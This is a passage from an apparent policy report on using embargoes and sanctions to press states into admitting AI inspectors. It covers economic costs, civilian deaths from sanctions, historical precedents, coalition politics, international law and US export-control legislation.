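If the United States were the target, it could retaliate by different means, such as taxing the sender's exports, excluding its banks from dollar payments or threatening to withdraw military protection. *Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) compares how much each side would lose if any two of 80 economies stopped trading. The United States would lose proportionally less than any of the others, and China less than any except the United States. South Korea, which makes most of the world's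 high-bandwidth memory, would lose 3.3% of its economic activity in a break with the United States, which would lose 0.2%, and 5.6% in a break with China, which would lose 0.9%. Taiwan would lose 7.4% in a break with China, which would lose 0.6%.

The model divides each economy into only 50 industries and assumes that buyers can replace much of what they lose from other suppliers in the same industry. It cannot represent the fact that a country as small as the Netherlands makes all the world's EUV machines, or that China makes nearly all the world's gallium. Its results are therefore a better guide to general trade retaliation than to a conflict over chokepoints.

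### The cost of sanctioning a major economy

The best-known study of a near-total financial embargo on China is *Sanctioning China in a Taiwan crisis*, which the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published with Rhodium Group in 2023. In its most severe scenario, the G7 sanctions China's central bank and its four largest commercial banks during a crisis short of war. That would put at risk about $3 trillion a year of trade and investment, and $3.7 trillion of Chinese reserves and overseas bank assets.

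Nobody publishes how much of China's trade the four banks handle, so the study assumes that their share of it matches their 39% share of Chinese banks' foreign assets. China's trade and investment flows came to $7.85 trillion a year, so sanctions could interrupt 39% of that, or about $3 trillion in payments. The loss of income would be smaller, because Chinese companies would gradually move their business to other banks.

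According to the study, such sanctions would be politically difficult unless China invades Taiwan or a war begins. A refusal to admit AI inspectors would be a much less visible provocation than an invasion, so a government would find it harder to justify the same cost to voters.

Other researchers have estimated the loss of output directly. *What if?* (Baqaee, Hinz and colleagues, 2023) models a complete break between a Western bloc and a bloc led by China and Russia. Bhattathiripad and Veetil's newer estimate covers a break between the United States and China alone. Bloomberg Economics, in a report carried by Insurance Journal (2026), estimates the cost of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan and of a war. The blockade and the war are not sanctions scenarios, but their estimated costs indicate what a sender would risk if an embargo led to fighting.

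| Scenario | Main assumptions | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and China stop trading | 10% of the trade evades the ban, 30% of the rest finds no replacement, and prices stay fixed | China 1.4% of economic activity, United States 0.6% |
| The Western and Chinese blocs stop trading | The break is sudden, and neutral countries trade with both blocs | Germany 4% of national spending in the first year, 1.5% in the long run |
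| China blockades Taiwan for a year | No Taiwanese chips get out; the United States and China impose 50% tariffs on each other | World 5.3% of GDP, China 8.9%, United States 3.2% |
| The United States and China fight over Taiwan for a year | They stop trading, US allies and China impose 50% tariffs, ports close and markets fall sharply | World 9.6% of GDP, China 11%, United States 6.6% |

China's relative loss from a break between the blocs would be about 60% higher than Germany's, according to the Kiel Institute's *Cost of decoupling from China for German economy severe but not devastating*. That implies a Chinese loss of over 6% in the first year. A phased break would avoid the worst of the early losses on both sides, but it would give the target more time to adapt.

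These figures are rough. Baqaee and colleagues leave out the fall in demand that usually follows such a shock, which they say could add about 30% to the short-run cost. The Bloomberg report leaves out the loss of Chinese minerals and magnets. Bloomberg's estimates also changed within four months. In February it put China's loss from a war at 11%, but in June it put Germany's loss at about 14%, roughly twice China's, according to Leonard (2026), in *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem*.

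### The cost of cutting off AI goods alone

An embargo limited to AI goods would stop far less trade than the $3 trillion in the Atlantic Council's scenario. Nvidia's licensed chip sales to China were $2.4 billion in the latest quarter, or nearly $10 billion a year at that rate. China spent about $50 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, and foreign companies' three-quarter share of a market that size would be worth about $37 billion. Together, these sales are roughly one sixtieth of the $3 trillion. This estimate leaves out memory, software and cloud services, but the total would still be far below $3 trillion with them included.

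The embargo would cost the United States and its allies little, partly because they have already stopped selling China their best chips and machines. That also leaves them with little more to threaten China with. Chinese retaliation could cost them more than the embargo itself. The Atlantic Council found that sanctions on China's aerospace industry might directly affect $2.2 billion of G7 exports, while Chinese retaliation could affect another $33 billion, 15 times as much.

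A similar embargo on the United States would be very expensive for the countries imposing it. TSMC gets about three quarters of its revenue from North American customers, so Taiwan's largest company would lose most of its revenue. The biggest American technology companies make up more than 30% of the S&P 500. If investors decided that the AI build-out was over, falling share prices would hurt pension funds and banks in the embargoing countries.

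### Harm to civilians

A broad embargo hurts households, whereas the loss of AI chips would mostly hurt companies and governments. *Banning the Worst Excesses of Economic Coercion* (Millar and Tilahun, 2026) reports that the UN embargo on Iraq contributed to economic contraction, failing water and sanitation systems and widespread deprivation. Researchers still disagree about how many people the embargo killed.

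A 1999 UNICEF survey of the parts of Iraq under government control found that deaths of children under five had risen from 56 per 1,000 births in the late 1980s to 131 in the late 1990s. UNICEF calculated that half a million fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if the earlier decline in mortality had continued. Campaigners widely cited this figure as the number of children killed by sanctions, although the 1991 war had also wrecked power stations and water plants.

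Surveys after Saddam's fall found no large rise in child deaths during the 1990s. Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded in *BMJ Global Health* (2017) that his government had manipulated the 1999 results to help get sanctions lifted. The later surveys make the half-million figure very hard to defend. They don't show that the embargo was harmless, because hunger, untreated illness and lost schooling can do lasting damage to children who survive.

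The broadest recent estimate comes from Francisco Rodríguez, Silvio Rendón and Mark Weisbrot, who compared death rates by age group in 152 countries from 1971 to 2021 (*The Lancet Global Health*, 2025). They associate unilateral sanctions (those imposed without the UN) with about 564,000 deaths a year, with a range of 368,000 to 761,000. The effect was largest for children under five.

Governments tend to sanction countries that are already suffering from war, repression or economic collapse, which also kill people. The researchers tried to account for this by giving more weight to unsanctioned countries that resembled the sanctioned ones, checking whether deaths rose before or after sanctions began, and looking for outside influences on the decision to impose them. These methods help, but they can't fully separate the effects of sanctions from those of a crisis that began at the same time.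 The study also found no clear effect from UN sanctions, which is surprising given how severe the embargo on Iraq was. Weisbrot co-directs a think tank that has long opposed broad American sanctions, which is a reason to want other teams to repeat the work but doesn't make the estimate wrong. Even if the true figure were a tenth as large, sanctions would be killing tens of thousands of people a year.

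Exempting food and medicine does not fully protect civilians. Millar and Tilahun explain that licences can be slow to arrive and that banks and shipping companies often refuse even legal business for fear of penalties. They recommend independent assessments of humanitarian harm. The dispute over Iraq suggests that these should begin before the embargo does, because a target seeking relief may exaggerate the harm and a sender seeking to continue may play it down.

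### How much harm could AI risk justify?

Millar and Tilahun would apply two principles from the laws of war, distinction and proportionality, to sanctions. Distinction means targeting those responsible and sparing civilians, while proportionality forbids harm that is excessive compared with the expected benefit. Many sanctioning governments resist strict limits, arguing that sanctions are meant to hurt enough to change a target's behaviour.

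People who expect advanced AI to kill everyone can accept proportionality and still defend a very harmful embargo. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so lowering the chance of extinction by one tenth of a percentage point would save 8.2 million lives on average. By that reckoning, an embargo that reduced the risk this much would be justified even if it killed 500,000 people. Eliezer Yudkowsky went further in a 2023 essay for *Time*, arguing that governments enforcing a ban on large training runs should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre, and should fear a war between countries less than a breach of the ban.

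But an embargo that made the target speed up its AI development could instead raise the chance of extinction by the same amount, and would then cause 8.2 million deaths on average, on top of those it caused directly. Whether the embargo makes an AI disaster more or less likely therefore matters far more than how bad the disaster would be. The government imposing the embargo would also be the one judging whether it was justified. It could use a small enough chance of a large enough catastrophe to excuse almost anything, and nobody can reliably measure the chance or the size of the catastrophe.

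The argument from catastrophe also does not support the most harmful sanctions in particular. A sender would have to show that stopping food, fuel or ordinary trade made inspections more likely than stopping chips alone would. Iran's experience from 2018 to 2021 gives little support to that claim, because heavier economic losses brought no extra access. A narrow AI embargo is much easier to justify, especially if hospitals and medical researchers can still rent computing power under licence.

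### The oil embargo on Japan

An embargo can also start a war that neither side would otherwise have chosen. In July 1941 Japan, which had been fighting in China for four years, moved troops into southern Indochina. President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States, and Britain and the Dutch East Indies took similar steps. Many historians think Roosevelt meant to let some oil sales continue, but his officials refused to release the money to pay for them. This stopped shipments from the United States, which had supplied about 80% of Japan's oil.

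Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told Emperor Hirohito that Japan had enough oil for two years, or about 18 months if it went to war. Each month of talks left the fleet with less fuel. The United States was also building warships much faster than Japan could. Japanese leaders doubted they could win a long war, but they thought their chances would be worse in 1943 than in 1941. In December 1941 they attacked Pearl Harbor and set out to capture the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

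To illustrate this reasoning with invented numbers, suppose that a government values victory at 100 and the harm it would suffer in any war at −60. It sees a 40% chance of winning now and a 20% chance in a year. Fighting now is therefore worth 40 − 60 = −20, and fighting later is worth 20 − 60 = −40. Before the embargo, the government kept the peace because leaving things as they were was worth 0. The embargo removes that option. The government would fight immediately if giving in were worth −30, but would give in if that were worth −10.

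Japan would have had to give up a great deal to meet American demands. The terms of 26 November required it to leave China as well as Indochina. Days earlier, American officials had drafted a three-month truce under which Japan would have left southern Indochina and received some oil for civilian use. Secretary of State Cordell Hull dropped the plan after China objected strongly. The truce might not have prevented the war, because Japan had decided before the oil embargo to expand southwards even at the risk of fighting the United States. But it would have slowed the fall in Japan's oil stocks, which was pushing Japan to attack soon.

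### Would an AI embargo make a target race?

AI chips last for years, whereas oil is used up, so a country under embargo can keep training AI after imports stop, but it falls behind other countries. In the earlier calculation, China's computing power fell by three quarters relative to America's in two years. A government that expected AI to decide the balance of power could see this as a reason to act while it still had a chance.

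A country under embargo could try to speed up its AI development by moving chips from civilian work to one large project and cutting back on safety tests. This would be a poor gamble for a country as far behind as China, which might do better to seek a deal that slowed both sides. The danger would be greater if the embargoed country were in the lead. If Taiwan and its partners stopped supplying the United States, American companies' lead would be largest on the day the embargo began, and they would have a strong reason to use it before others caught up.

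A target would also have more reason to hide its work. The export controls on China were meant to limit its computing power, but they created a market for smuggled chips. Inspectors would therefore have a harder job in China now than if Nvidia had sold the same number of chips there openly.

Taiwan is the most serious worry. China probably could not capture TSMC's factories in working order and keep them running, since they depend on foreign machines, parts and engineers. But it could stop them from supplying the United States. Bloomberg's war scenario assumes that production of advanced electronics would fall by 75% outside China, while manufacturers in China would be short of only 30% of their chips. A war could therefore narrow the AI gap between the United States and China while doing enormous damage to China. The more completely an embargo had already cut China off from Taiwan's chips,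 the less China would lose by cutting off everyone else.

The expected losses are still a strong deterrent, and Bloomberg considers a Chinese attempt to prevent Taiwan's independence a more likely cause of war. But Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund warns in her introduction to Greitens, Cooper and colleagues' *If China Attacks Taiwan* (2026) that Xi might accept very heavy losses if he thought doing nothing would lead to greater ones. An embargo alone would probably not persuade him of that, but it might if there were also signs that the United States was about to gain a lasting military advantage from AI.

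A sender could reduce these risks by limiting its own AI development while it waited for an answer. If its computing power grew no faster than the target's, the target would not fall further behind and would have less reason to hurry. The sender would have to let others verify this, or the target would assume the sender was cheating. The sender could also ask only for inspection and promise not to attack the sites it inspected, so the target would lose less by giving in. Continuing to buy and sell ordinary chips would leave China with more to lose from a war over Taiwan.

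The sender could also keep some computing power available to the target during talks, much as the 1941 truce would have supplied some oil. Renting it out would be safer than selling chips, because the supplier could cut off access if the talks failed. But the target could use the rented computing power for civilian work and move its own chips to a secret project, so the sender should rent out only a small amount, for a few weeks at a time.

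## The coalition, law and domestic support an embargo would need

Renting computing power to a target during talks gives the sender leverage only if the target can't rent as much elsewhere. The same is true of anything else the sender might withhold, so the sender needs other governments to restrict supply too. Which governments it needs depends on the target.

### A smaller state facing both powers

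If the United States and China both suspected a third country of hiding dangerous AI work, they would also need Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands to stop selling to it. All four trade so much with one or both powers that they would find it hard to refuse. With China taking part, the target could not buy from Huawei either. MIRI thinks that if China, the United States and their close allies all joined, it would be "virtually impossible" for any other country to make state-of-the-art AI hardware.

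The target of an embargo could still buy from someone who already had chips. Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, for example, might let local companies resell chips or rent out computing time. The United States can put pressure on such countries through its export licences. According to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, chip imports to five countries, including Malaysia, now need extra licences, but American companies operating there are exempt. Washington could therefore cut off local resellers while Google's and Microsoft's data centres kept operating. Losing American chips would hurt a host government far more than one small customer's business could benefit it, so most governments should cooperate. Smugglers could still supply a small secret project.

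An embargo is harder to enforce when the target has a powerful ally. China voted for every round of UN sanctions on North Korea from 2006 to 2017 but remained its main trading partner, largely because it feared a collapse on its border. The United States would face a similar conflict of interest if the target were Israel.

### China facing an American-led group

An embargo against China would require the United States to secure cooperation from the same four suppliers and from the countries where Chinese companies rent computing power. The suppliers would lose business. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that ASML expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China.

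The MATCH Act would give these allies little choice. Under the version that congressional leaders accepted in early December, American officials would negotiate with the allies for a time and then apply the controls to their companies anyway. An earlier version would have banned ASML's engineers from servicing restricted machines in China, but the new one would let them do so with American permission. The change is a concession to equipment makers, but it would also help the United States put pressure on China, because officials could grant permission once China admitted inspectors.

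Europe may be the weak point in an embargo on rented computing power. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, has been trying to rent more computing power there. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Some data centres that already serve Chinese companies need American permission to continue after 17 February 2027, and officials will decide case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

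Washington could make these licences conditional on inspection of the customer's data centres in China. That would put pressure on Moonshot and Alibaba, which rely heavily on overseas sites, but much less on developers that train in China. European governments might resist enforcing the condition if it brought Chinese retaliation. China has already banned exports of some goods to named European companies, including the German arms maker Rheinmetall. The law firm Steptoe's *Sanctions Update August 3 2026* (2026) suggests that these bans could weaken EU support for further trade measures.

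The sanctions on Russian oil show how much a large country outside the coalition can affect the harm done to the target. *Bystander on the Fence* (Morgan and Xia, 2026) models a contest between the sanctioning countries, Russia, and a "bystander" that combines India and China. The observed trade best matches the scenario in which the bystander cooperated with Russia, where Russia's welfare fell by 0.87%. If India and China had acted only in their own interest and used their buying power to push down the price, an embargo could have reduced Russia's welfare by 1.45%. If they had joined the sanctions, the maximum reduction would have been 2.15%.

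In the model, the sanctioning countries often do best by bidding for the bystander's support and letting Russia outbid them, because Russia loses whatever it pays. This would be a poor strategy for AI chips, because China would still get the chips even if a reseller charged it double.

### The United States facing the others

Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands all rely on American protection, and Taiwan would probably be the last of them to join an embargo. If Taiwan joined without South Korea, Samsung could take some of TSMC's orders, and Intel could make some chips in the United States.

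China would be more willing to join, and the United States would feel the loss of Chinese magnets within weeks. But China would bring its own demands over tariffs and Taiwan, making it harder for the coalition to promise Washington that admitting inspectors would end the pressure.

The middle-power agreement would start once its members had 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. World GDP is about $123.6 trillion in 2026, according to Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*, so members would need about $24.7 trillion. The table uses this total and takes national GDP figures mostly from *Largest economies in the world* (2026). Its population shares are approximate.

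| Group | GDP share | Population share | Control over AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, India, Japan, Britain, France and Italy | 20.1% | 23% | Some, through Japanese machines and German parts for ASML |
| Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan | 7% | 3% | Nearly all advanced fabrication, all EUV machines and most high-bandwidth memory |
| All nine together | 24% | 24% | Both of the above |

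The first group passes the GDP test so narrowly that a small fall in the rupee could make it fail. A coalition that included none of India, the United States and China would find it very hard to pass the population test. The EU, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil and Bangladesh together have about 1.62 billion people, just short of the 1.65 billion needed.

The agreement could therefore take effect without Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands. Those three and Japan could not bring it into effect by themselves, despite their control over chip supply. The drafters could add a third test based on chip supply, but one or two small countries could then delay the agreement.

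Members would also have to withstand American pressure. Marks, in *Chokepoints Cut Both Ways*, summarises the political scientist Michael Beckley's argument that most middle powers will eventually have to choose the United States or China as a patron. The United States has already threatened tariffs on countries that tax digital services. Canada, which had acted alone, dropped its digital tax in June 2025, two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) recommends that countries act together because a joint measure is harder to block.

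The EU is large enough to lead such a group. Its GDP exceeds China's at current prices, but Asialink's *The promise of a middle-power alliance* calls it an "incomplete" superpower. EU sanctions need the consent of all 27 member states, so the United States would have to win over only one to block them. Measures under a newer law against economic coercion need only a qualified majority, but that law is meant for responding to pressure on the EU, not for demanding inspections elsewhere.

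### Why the League of Nations left out oil

Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935. Article 16 of the League of Nations' Covenant required members to cut off all trade with a member that went to war in breach of its rules. About 50 members agreed to partial sanctions. They stopped arms sales and loans to Italy, stopped importing Italian goods, and banned exports to Italy of a few materials such as rubber and tin. Italy could still buy oil, coal and steel, and its troopships could still use the Suez Canal.

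The official reason for leaving out oil was that the United States, which was not a League member, could supply it instead. American oil sales to Italy rose that autumn. But League experts reported in February 1936 that an oil embargo would work in about three and a half months if all members took part and American sales returned to normal. President Roosevelt had asked companies not to profit from the war, though he had no legal power to stop the sales.

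Fear of war probably mattered more. Mussolini signalled that he would treat an oil embargo as a hostile act. France wanted Italy's help against Germany, and Britain did not want to fight in the Mediterranean without France. In December the British and French foreign ministers secretly offered Mussolini much of Ethiopia, and the League delayed its decision on oil into the new year. Italian troops took Addis Ababa in May, and the League ended its sanctions in July.

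The League's members chose sanctions that Italy could bear because they feared how it would respond to harsher ones. An AI coalition might likewise ban new chip sales, which China is already learning to do without, but keep servicing Chinese chip factories for fear that China would stop selling it magnets.

Sharing the losses might have helped. Connolly (2023) notes in *Between War and Words* that Article 16 also promised mutual support to reduce the cost of sanctions to members. More than 30 countries had signed a separate convention on financial aid to victims of aggression by 1931, but it depended on a disarmament treaty that was never concluded. The UN Charter gives members hurt by sanctions only the right to consult the Security Council. An AI agreement could do more, for example by guaranteeing orders for machines that ASML could no longer sell to China.

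Connolly considers broad, united coalitions the biggest determinant of success, but Hufbauer and colleagues warned that a larger coalition is not necessarily better. Senders often seek more partners for harder demands, so a simple comparison of outcomes could make large coalitions look weaker than they are. But a coalition assembled by dropping every measure that a member disliked could easily achieve less than two or three determined suppliers would.

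### What the United Nations can order

Under Article 41 of the UN Charter, the Security Council can require every UN member to cut off trade with a state. It must first find a threat to peace, and the resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto. China and the United States would each veto sanctions on itself, so this route is useful only against a smaller state. Russia, Britain and France could also veto those sanctions.

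A veto can also weaken sanctions that are already in force. From 2009 a panel of UN experts investigated violations of the sanctions on North Korea. In March 2024 Russia, which was using North Korean weapons in Ukraine, vetoed the panel's annual renewal. Thirteen Security Council members voted for renewal and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, later set up their own monitoring team, but it is not a UN body.

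The sanctions on North Korea had no expiry date, so Russia could end the monitoring but could not lift the sanctions. The United States could likewise keep the embargo on Iraq in place after the inspectors had made progress. An AI resolution should avoid both problems by giving its inspectors a permanent mandate and ending the sanctions when the inspectors report full access.

If a veto blocks the Council, the General Assembly can recommend sanctions under the 1950 Uniting for Peace procedure. Connolly notes that such resolutions are not binding. They could still help a coalition show that its demand had support beyond the target's rivals.

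### What governments can do without the United Nations

A country generally has no duty to trade. The International Court of Justice confirmed this in 1986 when it considered the American embargo on Nicaragua, but it also found that the embargo broke a friendship treaty between the two countries. A country planning an embargo therefore has to check its existing legal commitments.

For most countries, those promises include the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which generally forbid export bans. The rules have a security exception for goods that supply armed forces and for action during war or another "emergency in international relations". In 2019, a WTO panel decided that it could check whether such an emergency existed. In 2022, another panel rejected the United States' argument that the security exception justified its steel tariffs.

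The United States insists that only it can judge its own security. It appealed the WTO ruling against its steel tariffs to a body that has lacked enough judges to hear cases since 2019, so the ruling has no force. China complained to the WTO about the American chip controls in December 2022, and the United States has since expanded them. Trade law therefore does little to restrain a chip embargo, although a smaller country imposing sanctions might hesitate to weaken WTO rules it depends on.

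A sender may need to justify a sanction as a countermeasure if the sanction would break an obligation to the target, for example by freezing central bank reserves that international law protects. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission published in 2001, an injured state may temporarily break an obligation to a state that has wronged it. The response must be proportionate, aim to end the wrong and not involve force.

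A treaty cannot impose duties on a state without its consent, so it is hard to say what wrong a state commits by refusing inspectors under one it never signed. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the NPT gives other governments a legal basis, tied to the Security Council, for holding Iran to account. An AI treaty would provide no similar basis for action against a non-party.

Lawyers might instead use the general duty to prevent serious harm to other countries. The International Court of Justice has held that a government must assess the effects of an industrial project that could cause such harm across a border. Lawyers could similarly argue that a government must assess a dangerous AI project, and perhaps warn its neighbours. Giving foreign inspectors a right to enter the site would go much further than either of these duties.

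The Security Council could create that right. In 2006, after North Korea had left the NPT, the Council ordered it to give the IAEA access to people, documents, equipment and facilities. North Korea ignored most of this, but the order made its refusal a breach of international law. Without such an order, a coalition can lawfully refuse to sell chips to a non-party but has a much weaker case for freezing that country's reserves.

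### When an embargo becomes a blockade

The UN Charter treats an embargo as economic pressure without armed force, under Article 41, and a blockade as military action, under Article 42. In 1974 the General Assembly listed the blockade of a country's ports or coasts by another's armed forces as an act of aggression. A blockade is therefore lawful only in self-defence or with the Security Council's permission, as when the Council let Britain use force in 1966 to stop tankers carrying oil for Rhodesia.

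In 1962 President John F. Kennedy called his naval operation around Cuba a "quarantine", partly to avoid implying that he had started a war. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update July 20 2026* (2026) reports that President Trump reinstated the blockade of Iran on 13 July, the day he formally told Congress that American strikes had resumed.

MIRI's drafts include terms meant to make the use of force less provocative. Under Article XII of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft, members agree not to treat one another's protective actions as aggression. A non-party has not agreed to this, so it would keep its right of self-defence.

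A naval blockade would also be poorly suited to stopping AI chips, because they can be flown in. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg, so the servers for 10,000 chips would weigh about 160 tonnes and fit into two large cargo aircraft. The sender could stop the chips at the seller without using force. Otherwise it would have to close the target's airspace or search its planes, which is even closer to war.

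### Exporters, Congress and the power to lift sanctions

The sanctioning country's own companies may be the first to oppose an embargo. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, led a campaign that removed from the annual defence bill a measure that would have given American buyers priority for AI chips. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reports that an Nvidia executive helped run a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million to protect the industry's sales to China.

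The politics changed in November 2026 with a scandal over links between Nvidia's chief executive and Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting chips to China. By early December, Eastland reports, congressional leaders had approved adding three export-control bills to the defence bill: the MATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips abroad, which could also help inspectors. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation ahead of the H200, to China for at least 18 months.

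The Trump administration commented on the bills in November but did not endorse them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports that Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects Trump to sign the defence bill with almost anything in it because he wants money for the military and the Iran war.

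These laws would stop a president from dropping the controls for a quick trade deal, but they could also stop a president from trading the controls for inspections, which is the assurance dilemma Pauly describes. If the ban on Blackwell sales took effect in January and in March China offered to open its data centres, American negotiators could not offer those chips in return without going back to Congress.

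Legislators can be slow to lift sanctions even after a target has done what they asked. In 1974 Congress denied normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration. Russians could emigrate freely soon after the Soviet Union collapsed, and presidents regularly waived the penalty, but Congress did not repeal it for Russia until 2012, in a law that also imposed new sanctions over human rights. Congress could avoid such a delay with AI sanctions by including a way to end them in the original law, as it did when it let the American audit regulator end the threat to delist Chinese companies.

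### The threat over copied models

In July 2026 the United States threatened to sanction Chinese AI companies for a commercial reason. On 16 July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which matched the best American models on some tests. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the United States could sanction foreign developers if it found them stealing from American companies, SiliconANGLE reported. On 22 July the White House accused Moonshot of improperly using Nvidia chips and Anthropic's Fable model to build K3, according to Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026). Bessent wrote that sanctions and a place on the American trade blacklist "will be on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounted to theft, as Güldoğan reported in *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft* (2026).

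Moonshot says its gains came from a new design. China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusation baseless and said that American companies had also distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). It promised "all measures necessary" to defend China's interests, but also asked for more dialogue on AI. On the same day, the ministry protested against a new 12.5% American tariff, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026).

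Analysts told Shafaqna (2026) that the threat could badly hamper talks on AI safety. The talks still went ahead, and Bessent led the first session of the new AI dialogue before the September summit. But he would have to assure China that inspections were about safety after having threatened its companies over market competition.

That history could make China's leaders more reluctant to accept inspectors. An inspector checking a training run may need to see its data, which could show whether a company had distilled an American model. If American officials could use that evidence to justify commercial sanctions, *E*, the harm from exposure, would rise even for a company with no dangerous project. An inspection agreement could bar governments from using the evidence in trade or patent disputes, and a third party could hold the records. But China would still have to trust Washington to ignore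 what its inspectors had learned.

Sanctions over copying would also hurt American companies. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) lists Airbnb and DoorDash among the users of Chinese models. MacCarthy also doubts that the United States could organise a worldwide boycott so soon after its export controls had shut down Fable 5. Semafor's technology editor argued that companies should strengthen their own defences instead. Such defences seem to have worked better than the threat of sanctions. A source told The Business Times that safeguards against distillation had helped to delay the next flagship model from Z.AI, another Chinese developer.

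### Would a rival cheat anyway?

Some critics think the United States should not seek inspections at all. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), whose paper *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* is the source of NIPP's prediction that China would sign an agreement and break it, also argue that inspectors could not catch the cheating. The same model can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign without any change to a data centre's inventory. They also point out that other governments knew Germany was breaking the Versailles Treaty and did not stop it. They want the United States to deny China chips, machines and expertise unilaterally, and to press its allies to do the same.

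Inspectors can do little to check how a government uses a model, but they have a much better chance of detecting a large training run by comparing chip capacity with declared work. A rival could still cheat with hidden chips. Inspectors would not have to catch everything, but they would have to make it difficult to hide enough chips for a large run.

Enforcement of the Treaty of Versailles suffered more from a weak coalition than from poor inspection. Allied inspectors worked in Germany until 1927 and reported many violations, but their governments disagreed about how to respond. In March 1936 Germany sent troops into the Rhineland, which the treaty forbade, while France and Britain were still divided over oil sanctions on Italy. Agreeing on penalties beforehand would address that problem if governments were willing to carry them out.

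Denying China chips would require help from much the same allies as an embargo to enforce transparency, but would bring no transparency. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's control of chip technology has a half-life of five to ten years. If those estimates are right, the United States will have less to trade for inspections the longer it waits.

Their warning is most serious for a treaty like MIRI's, under which the United States would stop its own most advanced work and could fall behind a country that cheated. An agreement limited to access for inspectors would be less risky, because American companies could keep developing AI while the inspectors looked for hidden Chinese projects.
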